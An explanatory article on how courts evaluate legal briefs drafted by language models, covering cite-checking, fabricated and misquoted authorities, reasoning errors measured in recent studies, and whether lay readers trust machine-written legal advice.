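# How judges evaluate machine-generated legal reasoning they cannot verify

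## How courts normally test a legal argument

Courts in many countries now receive legal arguments that a language model wrote in whole or in part. A language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes text by predicting likely continuations. Lawyers and people who represent themselves (pro se litigants, in American usage) use these systems to draft briefs, the written arguments they file with a court. The judge has to decide whether the argument is right, usually without redoing the research behind it. Judges had to do this long before AI, and courts have rules and habits for doing it.

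### The parts of a legal argument

A legal argument usually has five parts: a rule, the authority for the rule, the facts, the application of the rule to the facts, and a conclusion. In an invented dispute over a rental deposit, the tenant's lawyer argues that a landlord who fails to account for a deposit within 30 days of the end of a tenancy must return all of it (the rule). She cites a housing statute and an appeal court's decision, *Harlow v. Pike*, in which the judges ruled that a tenancy ends on the day the tenant hands back the keys (the authority). Her client handed back the keys on 1 March, and the landlord sent his list of deductions on 9 April (the facts). The list came 39 days after the tenancy ended, nine days late (the application), so the landlord owes the whole deposit (the conclusion).

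An authority is a statute, rule or earlier decision that a lawyer cites to support a legal proposition. Earlier decisions matter because of precedent, the principle in the English legal tradition that a court must generally follow what the courts above it have decided on the same point. Only the holding, which is what the earlier court decided, is binding, and the judges' other remarks are not. Suppose the judges in *Harlow* also remarked that a landlord who sends his list by email might have more time. Nobody in *Harlow* had sent an email, so the remark is not part of the holding, and a later brief that presents it as the rule misstates the case.

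The landlord's lawyer can accept every citation in the tenant's brief and still dispute its conclusion. He argues that the tenant in *Harlow* left the flat empty, while this one left a bed and a wardrobe there until 20 March, so the 30 days should run from that date. Nobody can look up whether the furniture makes a difference, because that is a matter of legal judgement.

Cite-checking is narrower. It confirms that each authority exists, that the brief quotes it correctly, that it supports the stated proposition, and that it is still good law, meaning that no later court or legislature has undone it. Some of these steps take much more work than others. Checking that a case exists requires only a lookup. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service for developers from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that matches citations against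 more than 18 million in its collection. To check a case's later history, lawyers use a citator, an index that flags decisions which later courts have overturned or weakened. The best-known American citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, belong to the paid research services Lexis and Westlaw. Hicks knows of no way to check whether a case supports the point except to read it carefully. Even if every citation in the tenant's brief passed these checks, the dispute over the wardrobe would remain unsettled.

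A language model can produce all five parts of such an argument because it has learned from many texts how legal arguments run. But it works by predicting plausible words, so it can write fluently about *Harlow* even if the case doesn't exist or its judges never ruled on keys. Citations are particularly easy to imitate because they always have the same format, according to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who collects court decisions on such errors and spoke to AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). The case that made the problem famous, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), involved at least six decisions that did not exist. When the opponent and the court asked about them, the lawyers handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's entry in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

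### Why judges do not redo the work

To derive the tenant's argument independently, a judge would have to research the law on deposits from scratch, then do the same for the landlord's argument. No court has the staff for that. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that American federal courts took in an average of about 37,800 civil cases a quarter in the period after ChatGPT's release, excluding prisoner petitions. Judges therefore work from what the parties give them and rely on several checks to keep the parties honest.

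The filer's signature comes earliest. A lawyer who signs a brief answers for its accuracy however it came about, a long-standing rule that KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) describes as the basis of the recent AI penalties. With it goes a duty of candour, the obligation not to mislead the court. When a Texas lawyer blamed AI for quotations his cited cases did not contain, Judge Maya Guerra Gamble told him, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature as a sworn officer of the court", as Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025) reported. (A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes on a party or lawyer.)

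The signature works because a lawyer has a licence and a reputation to lose. A self-represented litigant risks neither. *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025) notes that judges have generally treated such litigants leniently and seldom fined them. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of federal civil cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. The study does not establish that AI caused the rise, but it means judges can rely less on the signature in a larger share of what they read.

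The argument is next tested by the opponent, who has a motive to find the flaw and often knows the file better than the judge. The principle that a judge must hear both sides before deciding is fundamental to natural justice, according to *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026), and it also helps catch errors. In one foreclosure appeal described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the plaintiff's counsel noticed that six cases cited in the other side's opening brief did not exist.

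A judge's law clerks read the papers, look up the main authorities and advise the judge. Judges also catch errors themselves. The Straits Times reported that Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of Louisiana found seven quotations in a motion in a personal injury case that the cited decisions either did not contain or did not support.

Appeal is the last formal check, and it covers the judge's work as well as the lawyers'. The law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which an order cited a nonexistent appellate decision. In October 2026, a federal appeals court vacated a later injunction in the case and reassigned the case to another judge. But an appeal happens only if the loser can pay for one, and by then the ruling may already have taken effect.

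All of these checks are selective. Someone has to decide which of forty citations to spend an hour on, and readers have long used the quality of the writing as an informal guide.

### Good prose as a sign of good thinking

James Mixon, managing attorney at a division of the California Court of Appeal, argues in *The brief on my desk is good* (2026) that a sound brief is no longer evidence of a capable person's work, because AI can produce one without the labour it used to take. He describes redrafting one paragraph four times until he had to add a clause naming the weakness he had been avoiding for two weeks. Shepard's and the other citators never had this effect, since they found cases and left the reasoning to the lawyer. Mixon now pulls the citation and reads the case himself, doing work the writer may have skipped.

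Mixon supports the idea that good prose was once a reliable sign of sound reasoning with memories rather than measurements, and one of those memories weakens his case. As a young lawyer he would hand a memo to a partner, who skimmed it, told him to file it and never re-read the cases. A reader who doesn't check the cases cannot learn how often good writing has misled him. Mixon also grants that fluent, shallow lawyers existed before AI. And when both sides have capable lawyers, the judge receives two well-written briefs that reach opposite conclusions, so the quality of the writing can't show which conclusion is correct. At most it suggests that a competent person spent many hours on the brief.

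Evidence from outside the law supports that weaker claim. Economists call an act a signal when the effort or expense it takes makes it informative about the person who performs it. Workers on the job platform Freelancer.com used to signal ability by tailoring their applications to the job, but these signals became far less informative after language models spread, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened when the platform gave some workers a tool that writes cover letters. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, with a larger decline among experienced employers, and employers turned to work histories instead. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that complex writing used to go with better peer-review outcomes, but that in manuscripts written with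 a language model's help, more complex writing goes with worse outcomes.

The nearest evidence from courts concerns complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Cohen-Sasson scored complaints by self-represented plaintiffs on three features typical of machine-written prose: sentences of even length, certain favoured words, and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints written without a court form after ChatGPT's release, those flagged by this scoring looked better supported, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.40 for the rest. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others.

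That gap has several possible explanations. The score detects a writing style and cannot confirm that anyone used AI. Flagged plaintiffs were also more often first-time filers, and AI may help more people with weak claims to file them. Wins were too rare for a useful comparison. Complaints by laypeople also cannot settle anything about briefs by lawyers, which are Mixon's subject. The figures do show that, in this group, more citations did not go with more success.

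So Mixon is probably right about the change, as long as the old signal isn't overrated. Good prose was a usable sign of effort and skill, which few readers ever checked, but not of correctness. The habits that replace relying on it may cause other problems. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* warns that reviewers may fall back on an author's pedigree and institution. A judge who relied on the law firm's name in the same way would be hardest on new lawyers and people without a lawyer.

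### What "cannot verify" means

People who say that a judge cannot verify a machine-written argument may be referring to any of three obstacles, which need different remedies.

Often the obstacle is time. The judge in the deposit case knows how to read *Harlow* and could do it in twenty minutes, but the brief cites forty cases and there are other briefs. Bad filings leave judges even less time. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI systems handle missing legal authority, points out that somebody has to check the citations, and the court must then hold hearings and decide on sanctions. More clerks or better software would help, because a competent reader can find the answer.

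Lack of expertise is harder to fix. Most judges are generalists, and one who has spent a career on contracts and crime may have to rule on patent or pension law. That judge may read the cited case carefully and still not see that specialists understand it differently, or that the brief leaves out the decision everyone in the field would start from. Extra hours help only if the judge can use them to learn the field. Mixon similarly argues that young lawyers who hope to learn by auditing AI drafts can't catch a plausible but wrong citation unless they already have the competence the drafts appear to show.

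Some cases have no agreed right answer to check an argument against. Appeal judges regularly disagree with each other after reading the same record and the same authorities. Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis used such split decisions from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States to test how easily advocates sway AI systems that play the judge. The wardrobe question could be one of these cases. A judge can still check whether the authorities are real and whether the brief deals with the other side's best point, and can reject an argument that fails either test. Beyond that, the judge has to choose and give reasons, and no expert or software can certify that the choice is correct.

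### How many cases courts have caught

The most widely quoted measure of the problem is Charlotin's database. He began it in April 2025, and it held 99 cases that May. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by late November 2026. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on content a language model had made up, typically a citation to a decision or quotation that does not exist. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. An entry need not involve a penalty. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 concerned self-represented litigants and 587 concerned lawyers.

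Charlotin finds cases through reader referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, so his total depends on where people look. In early June 2026 his database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning label on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries in October by including suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee cautions that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get, so his figures do not show which countries have the most careful lawyers.

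A larger gap is the fabricated cases that never reach a written decision. "I can only cover cases where people got caught," Charlotin told Hiltzik. He misses a fabricated case if neither the opponent nor the judge looked it up, or if a lawyer quietly withdrew it after a phone call from the other side.

The count also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings a language model helped to write. Cohen-Sasson's figures give a rough idea of the scale. Self-represented plaintiffs start about 6,400 federal civil cases a quarter. In the two large categories of case the study covered, the share of freely drafted complaints with machine-like style was 13.9 percentage points higher than data from before ChatGPT would predict. By comparison, 885 entries from all American courts over more than three years is a small number. Most of these filings may contain no errors, or most of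 the errors may have gone unnoticed, and the database does not show which.

The recent trend in Charlotin's count is also hard to interpret. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He credits better AI models for the decline, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may well be right about invented cases, but the latest quarters are probably the least complete, since decisions take time to reach him, and the errors are changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Those are harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist, so a falling count could mean that filings have improved or that courts are missing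 more errors.

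## The errors in machine-written legal reasoning and how hard each is to find

How easily a court misses an error depends largely on what someone would have to read to find it. The invented paragraph below contains seven errors and is the kind a language model might write for the tenant in the deposit dispute.

> A landlord must account for a deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy or return all of it. Housing Act, section 12(1). A tenancy ends when the tenant hands back the keys, which is "the sole and conclusive test". *Harlow v. Pike*. Belongings left in the flat make no difference. *Brandt v. Osei*. The tenant need not show that the delay cost her anything. *Lowe v. Carver*. A landlord who misses the deadline also owes a penalty equal to the deposit. *Nairn v. Stott*. Here the tenant handed back the keys on 1 March and the landlord sent his list on 9 April, nine days late. He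 made no complaint in that time, so he cannot have found any damage.

The table lists the errors in rough order of the work it takes to find them.

| Error | In the invented paragraph | What a checker must read |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | *Brandt v. Osei* does not exist | An index of decisions |
| False quotation | The words "the sole and conclusive test" appear nowhere in *Harlow* | The text of *Harlow*, with a search for the phrase |
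| Misgrounded citation | *Lowe v. Carver* exists, but its judges decided only who holds a deposit after the building is sold | All of *Lowe* |
| Overruled or outdated authority | A higher court overruled *Nairn v. Stott* two years ago | A citator, then the later decision |
| Omitted contrary authority | In *Reyes v. Lunt*, the same appeal court ruled that a tenant who left her car in the garage had not ended her tenancy | The law on the point, from a fresh search |
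| Right rule wrongly applied | Section 12(2) allows 60 days if the tenant leaves no forwarding address, and this tenant left none | The whole of section 12 and the evidence in the case |
| Invalid inference | The landlord's silence does not show that the flat was undamaged | Only the paragraph |

The order of difficulty depends partly on the checker's tools. A lawyer who pays for a citator can find out that a court overruled *Nairn* in less time than she would need to read *Lowe*. The invalid inference is the hardest error to find, even though finding it takes no research, because the checker can't use a database or decision to confirm that it is an error.

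### Fabricated cases and false quotations

The checker searches for *Brandt v. Osei* by name and gets no result. In the United States, a missing result does not prove that the case is fake, because no free service holds every decision. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave several AI systems excerpts from briefs and let them search CourtListener, the Free Law Project's database of opinions. The excerpts included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A hurried clerk could make the same mistake. In Canada, the free national database CanLII has nearly complete coverage of cases since 2001, so one tribunal could describe the check as "a simple search on CanLII".

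A careless lookup can miss some fabrications. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision with a Westlaw number that belonged to an unrelated New York case. Anyone who checked only that the number led to a real decision would have accepted the citation.

The checker has to open *Harlow* and search for the phrase to find the false quotation. Liu and colleagues made false quotations for their test by replacing one or two words with synonyms, which preserves the meaning and gives a reader no reason for suspicion. GPT-5 with search tools caught 95.2% of them but also raised many false alarms, and weaker models caught around half. GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, mainly because many free copies of opinions lack the official page numbers. A wrong page number rarely changes the law, but the judge then has to search the whole opinion for the passage.

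### Real cases that do not support the point

A misgrounded citation refers to a real authority that does not support the proposition. *Lowe v. Carver* passes every lookup, and because it concerns deposits, a skim would not raise suspicion either. The checker has to read the whole decision to be sure that the judges never discussed whether a tenant must show loss.

Paid research tools make this error too. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI assistants in Westlaw and Lexis produce reasonable-sounding text but often cite cases for principles those cases do not contain. For example, the defender said, an assistant asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a case that does not support the answer.

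Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, measured how well language models detect inaccurate claims about court decisions. They built 3,396 short claims from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, in the form lawyers put in brackets after a citation ("holding that..."). Some claims were accurate, some contradicted the decision, and some added a detail or argument that the decision never mentioned. Seven models each received the full decision and one claim at a time. They wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that contradicted the decision and 15.4% of those that added something to it. To confirm that a claim has no basis in a decision, a reader has to check the whole text rather than find one passage that contradicts the claim.

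The models varied widely around the average. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.67% of the baseless claims, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, accepted 48.76%. Gemini 3 Flash also helped to build the test, which may have favoured it. A lawyer would forgive a few of the supposed mistakes. One decision named only the section of a traffic law that the defendant had broken, and the claim described the offence in plain English as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The section does cover that offence, but Demir and Canbaz counted acceptance as an error because those words do not appear in the decision. Accepting wording that is absent from the decision is dangerous in other cases, because a model may accept a statement that is true in general but that the cited case did not establish.

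The models also had trouble telling majority opinions from dissents (opinions by judges who disagreed with the outcome). Their average accuracy was 86% when a claim attributed the majority's ruling to a dissent, or the reverse, compared with 97% when a claim altered a condition in the ruling. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, treat this as a separate kind of failure, in which a brief presents a dissent, a passing remark or a textbook as binding law. The quotation itself may be accurate. For example, a checker who searches *Harlow* for the remark about lists sent by email will find it, but only someone who reads the surrounding pages will see that the court's decision did not depend on it.

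### How often models get the sources wrong

The most often quoted error rates are old. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models gave false answers to questions about American federal cases between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. Varun Magesh and colleagues then tested the research tools that legal publishers were selling in 2024. These tools use retrieval, meaning they search a collection of legal documents and then write an answer from what they find. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) puts the error rate from that test at over 17%. This figure describes the tools as they were in 2024, and vendors have had two years to change them since.

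In a newer study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval systems built for research, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models, on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. The best system used GPT-5, and its answers contained at least one unsupported claim 8.3% of the time on the civil code and 20.1% of the time on the EU regulation. With the other search method, GPT-5's rate on the regulation rose to 36.2%. Rates for systems built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, reached nearly half. The paper's separate rates for outright contradictions are sometimes higher than these totals, which should be impossible under its definitions, so all its figures need some caution. They also don't show how the commercial tools perform today, because Das and colleagues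 did not test them.

Questions that contain a false assumption were particularly risky in a second set of 142 questions, which people wrote. Litigants can easily ask such questions. A tenant who has read an old article about *Nairn* might ask how to claim the penalty, and a model that doesn't correct the assumption will explain how to claim a penalty the law no longer provides.

Models also seem to cite statutes more accurately than cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked each mention of a statute or precedent in exam answers by models that included OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. The annotator found that 66.9% of the mentions of precedents were false, compared with 14.8% for statutes. American briefs rely heavily on precedent, but Japanese exam questions are too different from American litigation for these rates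 to apply to it.

### Law that has changed and law that the brief leaves out

A citator will flag *Nairn v. Stott* within seconds. The checker then has to read the later decision, because courts often overrule a case on one point and leave the rest standing. People without a paid subscription may not see the flag. Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener doesn't show whether a precedent is still good law. A self-represented tenant could therefore look up *Nairn* there, read it, find that it supports her and still be wrong.

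Language models are prone to relying on outdated law because they learn from texts written before the law changed. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 17 Chinese and English legal tasks and examined the mistakes of DeepSeek-R1, one of the two strongest. The model lacked sufficient and up-to-date legal knowledge, among other shortcomings. It dates from early 2025, and a newer model with access to current sources may do better.

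*Reyes v. Lunt* is harder to find because nothing in the paragraph points to it. The checker has to research when a tenancy ends independently of the brief, work that judges count on the parties to do. The omission also affects whether the argument is proper. For Taranukhin and Shwartz, a losing argument can still be proper if it states current law accurately, presents any proposed extension of the law as an argument, and discloses contrary authority. The tenant's lawyer could have disclosed *Reyes* and argued that a wardrobe in a bedroom is different from a car in a garage, but she left the case out and so presented a contested point as settled.

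There is little evidence on how often models make either mistake. Liu and colleagues planted five types of error in briefs, but not overruled or omitted authority. Demir and Canbaz compared each claim with a single decision, which cannot show that a later court overruled it or that a contrary case exists. A tool could therefore score perfectly on both tests and still miss *Nairn* and *Reyes*.

### The right rule on the wrong facts

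The first sentence of the invented paragraph states section 12(1) correctly. A reader can find the error only by reading section 12(2), which sets a 60-day limit, and then learning from the evidence that the tenant left no forwarding address. On those facts, the landlord sent his list in time.

Taranukhin and Shwartz give a real American counterpart. Someone who has lost a civil case against the federal Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The deadline is 60 days because a federal agency is a party. An answer that says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) relies on a real rule about the right subject, but the next paragraph of the rule governs cases involving federal agencies. A check that the rule exists, concerns appeals and contains the number 30 would pass this wrong answer.

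A filing can cite real cases and still get the facts wrong. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), an opinion piece by the litigators Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer, describes an opponent's brief that cited real cases accurately. But the brief referred to a lawyer's sworn declaration that did not exist, and its arguments rested on assumptions unconnected to the record, meaning the evidence and documents in the case. In another matter, an opponent's lawsuit alleged breaches of contract and quoted provisions that appeared nowhere in the contract. Swick and Ganer are writing about their own opponents, and they infer that AI wrote these documents. Their account does show that checking citations would not have exposed the errors, because only people who knew the record could see them.

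In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested the application of law to facts more systematically. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 30 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write an assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation. The Court decides these cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression and, if so, whether the interference was permitted by law, served a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's assessments in 22 of the cases with the Court's.

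Even without instructions on method, GPT-5.4 performed each step in 96% of instances on average, and the students rated the thoroughness of the steps at 3.95 out of 5. With a description of the method written by a legal expert, the rating rose to 4.45, but the predictions did not improve. They were right in 77% of cases with the description and 82% without it, a difference of one case. Always guessing "violation" would also have been right in 77% of cases. Across all the rated assessments, thoroughness had almost no correlation with a correct prediction (r = 0.08).

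So a correct result is poor evidence of sound reasoning, and thorough reasoning is little assurance that the result is correct. The study is too small to show that result and reasoning are unrelated. Any real connection would be hard to detect because most ratings were close to the top of the scale and few predictions were wrong. The task was also easier than writing a brief, since the model received facts the Court had already established and a list of the precedents the Court had used.

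*Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, illustrates the errors. The Court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 addressed the necessity step but omitted this practical point. In one version, it also gave weight to a lower Turkish court's ruling that the country's Constitutional Court had overturned, the same kind of error as relying on *Nairn*. It also concluded vaguely that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness, whereas the Court always gives a firm answer. Part of the Court's reasoning on lawfulness rested on submissions that the model was not given, so the difference is not entirely due to model error.

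### Conclusions that do not follow

The last sentence of the invented paragraph rests on two true premises, that the landlord had the keys for 39 days and that he made no complaint. It does not follow that the flat was undamaged, because he may have been waiting for a repair quote. A careful reader can spot this error when both premises are in one sentence, but it is harder to find in a thirty-page brief, where they may be ten pages apart with real authorities in between.

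*COURTREASONER* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) measures such errors most directly. For each of 50 American appellate opinions, the researchers gave AI systems the facts, a legal question and a side to argue for, and had them write the whole reasoning section of the judgment. The systems, all from early 2025 or before, included GPT-4o Deep Research, o3 with web search and Gemini Deep Research. American lawyers and paralegals then graded 292 outputs from 0 to 4 on three points: whether the cited cases were relevant, whether the output identified the conditions under which each cited rule applies, and whether the argument showed that the facts met those conditions.

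According to the abstract, more than 60% of the outputs contained invalid arguments and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. The paper does not explain how these percentages were calculated from the grades, and the cutoff for a failing grade makes a large difference. When GPT-4o Deep Research had all the facts and argued for the side that had won, 21% of its outputs got full marks for validity and another 67% got a 3, which the grading guide defines as mostly valid with minor gaps. Some of the "invalid" arguments may therefore have had only small flaws. A 3 for citations is less reassuring, because it means about half of the cited cases were only remotely relevant.

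GPT-4o's grades fell when the researchers changed the task in two ways. When they deleted the fact that had mattered most to the real court, the share of outputs graded 3 or 4 for validity fell from 88% to 47%, though they ran this on only 15 examples. When they asked GPT-4o to argue for the side that had lost, its average grade fell from 3.08 to 2.25 for validity and from 3.33 to 2.42 for citations. Losing sides often have weaker cases, which may account for some of the drop. The drop still matters for courts, because at least one of the two briefs in any dispute has to defend the side that will lose.

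The graders found validity the hardest point to assess. On GPT-4o's standard outputs, two annotators gave matching grades 76% of the time for validity and 84% of the time for citation relevance. Han and colleagues also had five language models grade the legal text with the same guide. For the validity of GPT-4o's standard outputs, the models' grades correlated with the lawyers' at between 0 and 0.29. On arguments for the losing side, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 reached 0.81, but no model was reliable across all the settings. Newer models did not clearly do better in the Human Rights Court study, where the grades from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro correlated at between 0.16 and 0.33 with the law students' ratings of thoroughness.

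### Judging which difference matters

Many legal disputes depend on distinguishing a precedent, which means arguing that its facts differ from the present case in a way that matters. The landlord's lawyer did this when he pointed out that the tenant in *Harlow* had left the flat empty. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) splits this skill into three tasks of increasing difficulty.

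The first task is to list every difference that could weaken the comparison with the precedent, such as the furniture in the deposit case. The second is to take one difference and decide how each side could use it. The tenant can play the furniture down if another fact serves the same legal purpose, such as an email in which she gave up any claim to the flat. The landlord can emphasise it if no such fact exists. Both may be possible at once, because one fact can bear on several legal issues. The third is to find all the significant differences between two cases, which are those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot play down.

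The researchers generated 253 pairs of cases for each task from a well-known model of American trade-secret law. Each case had four facts, each labelled with the side it favoured, and a diagram showed how facts supported legal issues. A program worked out the correct answers from fixed rules. The language models tested, all from 2025, included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3.

All the models scored 100% on listing the differences. On judging how each side could use a single difference, the reasoning models scored between 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92% (GPT-5). On finding all the significant differences, they scored between 11% and 34%. The version of Qwen3 that works through intermediate steps scored 34% on this last task, while a version that does not scored 0%. On the second task, GPT-5 generated about 45% more text before its wrong answers than before its correct ones, so longer reasoning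 was not a sign of a correct answer.

The low scores on the last task are partly due to strict marking, since one missing or extra difference made the whole answer wrong. But combining the separate judgements also seems to be difficult in itself. The paper's worked example has four differences to assess. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right about 72% of the time, but it scored below 34% on the task.

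These were puzzles with labelled facts and fixed rules, so the percentages are not error rates for briefs. The paper also tested no later models. The pattern is still useful to a judge, because a machine-written brief may accurately list every difference between *Harlow* and the present case and still fail to pick the one that matters.

### Whether errors are moving from fabrication to reasoning

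If models are inventing fewer cases but reasoning no better, courts will face fewer errors that a search can expose, and a larger share of the errors will take careful reading to find. There is fairly good evidence that fabrication has declined. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25% of its citations, and a GPT-4o version from mid-2024 fabricated 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with twenty citations would contain one or two fabrications on average.

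Newer models also cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, which take longer to check. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that prominent law firms were still filing documents with AI hallucinations in April 2026. Fabrication is much rarer than in 2023, but the newest model in this comparison did worse than one from more than a year earlier.

No one has tracked reasoning errors across model generations in the same way. The studies of American opinions, trade-secret puzzles and human rights cases used different tasks and grading scales, so nobody can compare their results to find a trend. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the three studies, produced well-structured work that students rated highly, which gives no reason to think reasoning is getting worse.

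Han and colleagues' collection of graders' comments gives some evidence of the mix of errors at a single point in time. Factual errors made up 24% and circular reasoning 20%, while wrong citations made up 4% and misquotations 8%. The systems being graded could search the web, which probably helped them avoid inventing cases. The federal appeals court that noticed a shift towards false quotations and misstatements of law in early 2026 described something similar, as did Swick and Ganer, though courts and opponents report only the errors they notice.

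The mix of errors is therefore likely to shift, mostly because fabrication has fallen, since no one has shown that reasoning has deteriorated. This shift would make a judge's work harder even if the total number of errors fell. In the invented paragraph, a clerk would find the *Brandt v. Osei* error in a minute, which would give the judge a reason to distrust the other sentences. A better model would leave *Brandt* out but might still make the mistake about the 60 days.

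## Whether lay readers can tell sound legal reasoning from unsound

A reader needs some idea of how statutes work to notice the mistake about the 60 days, and many people who decide legal questions have never studied law.

### Who decides without legal training

In England and Wales, lay magistrates hear most criminal cases. These volunteers usually sit in twos or threes, with a legally qualified adviser who advises them on the law. In some American states, including New York and Texas, people without a law degree can serve as town justices or justices of the peace. They decide small claims and minor offences, and may have no lawyer in the room to advise them. British employment tribunals can seat lay members beside a legally trained judge. In an arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case, the parties can choose an engineer or an accountant to decide. Courts in many countries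 won't reopen the result merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

Litigants are probably the largest group of lay readers. The tenant in the deposit case has to decide whether to believe the invented paragraph before any judge sees it, and she may have nobody to ask. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the American Legal Services Corporation that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. In England and Wales, a 2012 statute removed or limited legal aid for many housing, welfare and family disputes.

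Nearly all the evidence on lay readers comes from litigants and members of the public. It applies less directly to magistrates, who can ask their adviser about a doubtful point.

### Would people act on machine-written advice?

For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments with UK residents. They prepared 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts in a British legal advice forum. ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered all of them, and so did three specialist lawyers. Each participant read all 18 questions, nine with the model's answer and nine with a lawyer's.

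In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half the participants in Experiment 1 saw each answer labelled with its source, either a lawyer or a language model. Experiment 2 repeated the unlabelled version with new participants.

| Experiment | Participants | Author shown | Mean rating, model's advice | Mean rating, lawyers' advice |
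|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Without labels, participants preferred the model's advice both times, by about half a point and then a quarter of a point. With labels, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The statistical evidence that labels changed the preference was weak, so these results don't establish that labels corrected people's judgement. The high ratings for both kinds of advice may matter more. People said they were fairly ready to act on one paragraph from an unknown author, though they had no real dispute and lost nothing if the advice was bad.

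The experiments do not explain the preference. The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to their 170, but scored as harder to read on a standard formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that language models tend to sound certain, while lawyers tend to hedge.

In Experiment 3, 110 other people rated each text from 1 ("definitely LLM generated") to 6 ("definitely lawyer generated"). The researchers converted each person's ratings into a score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the average was 0.59. Roughly, a typical participant comparing a text of each kind would rank 59 pairs in 100 correctly. That is reliably better than chance, but not much use for telling whether a lawyer or an LLM wrote a particular document.

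No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments with newer models, whose style may be easier or harder to recognise.

### Recognising the author and recognising an error

The three experiments measured how confident participants were in the advice and whether they could tell who wrote it. Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not evaluate the advice's accuracy, so participants who preferred the model's answers may have chosen the better advice.

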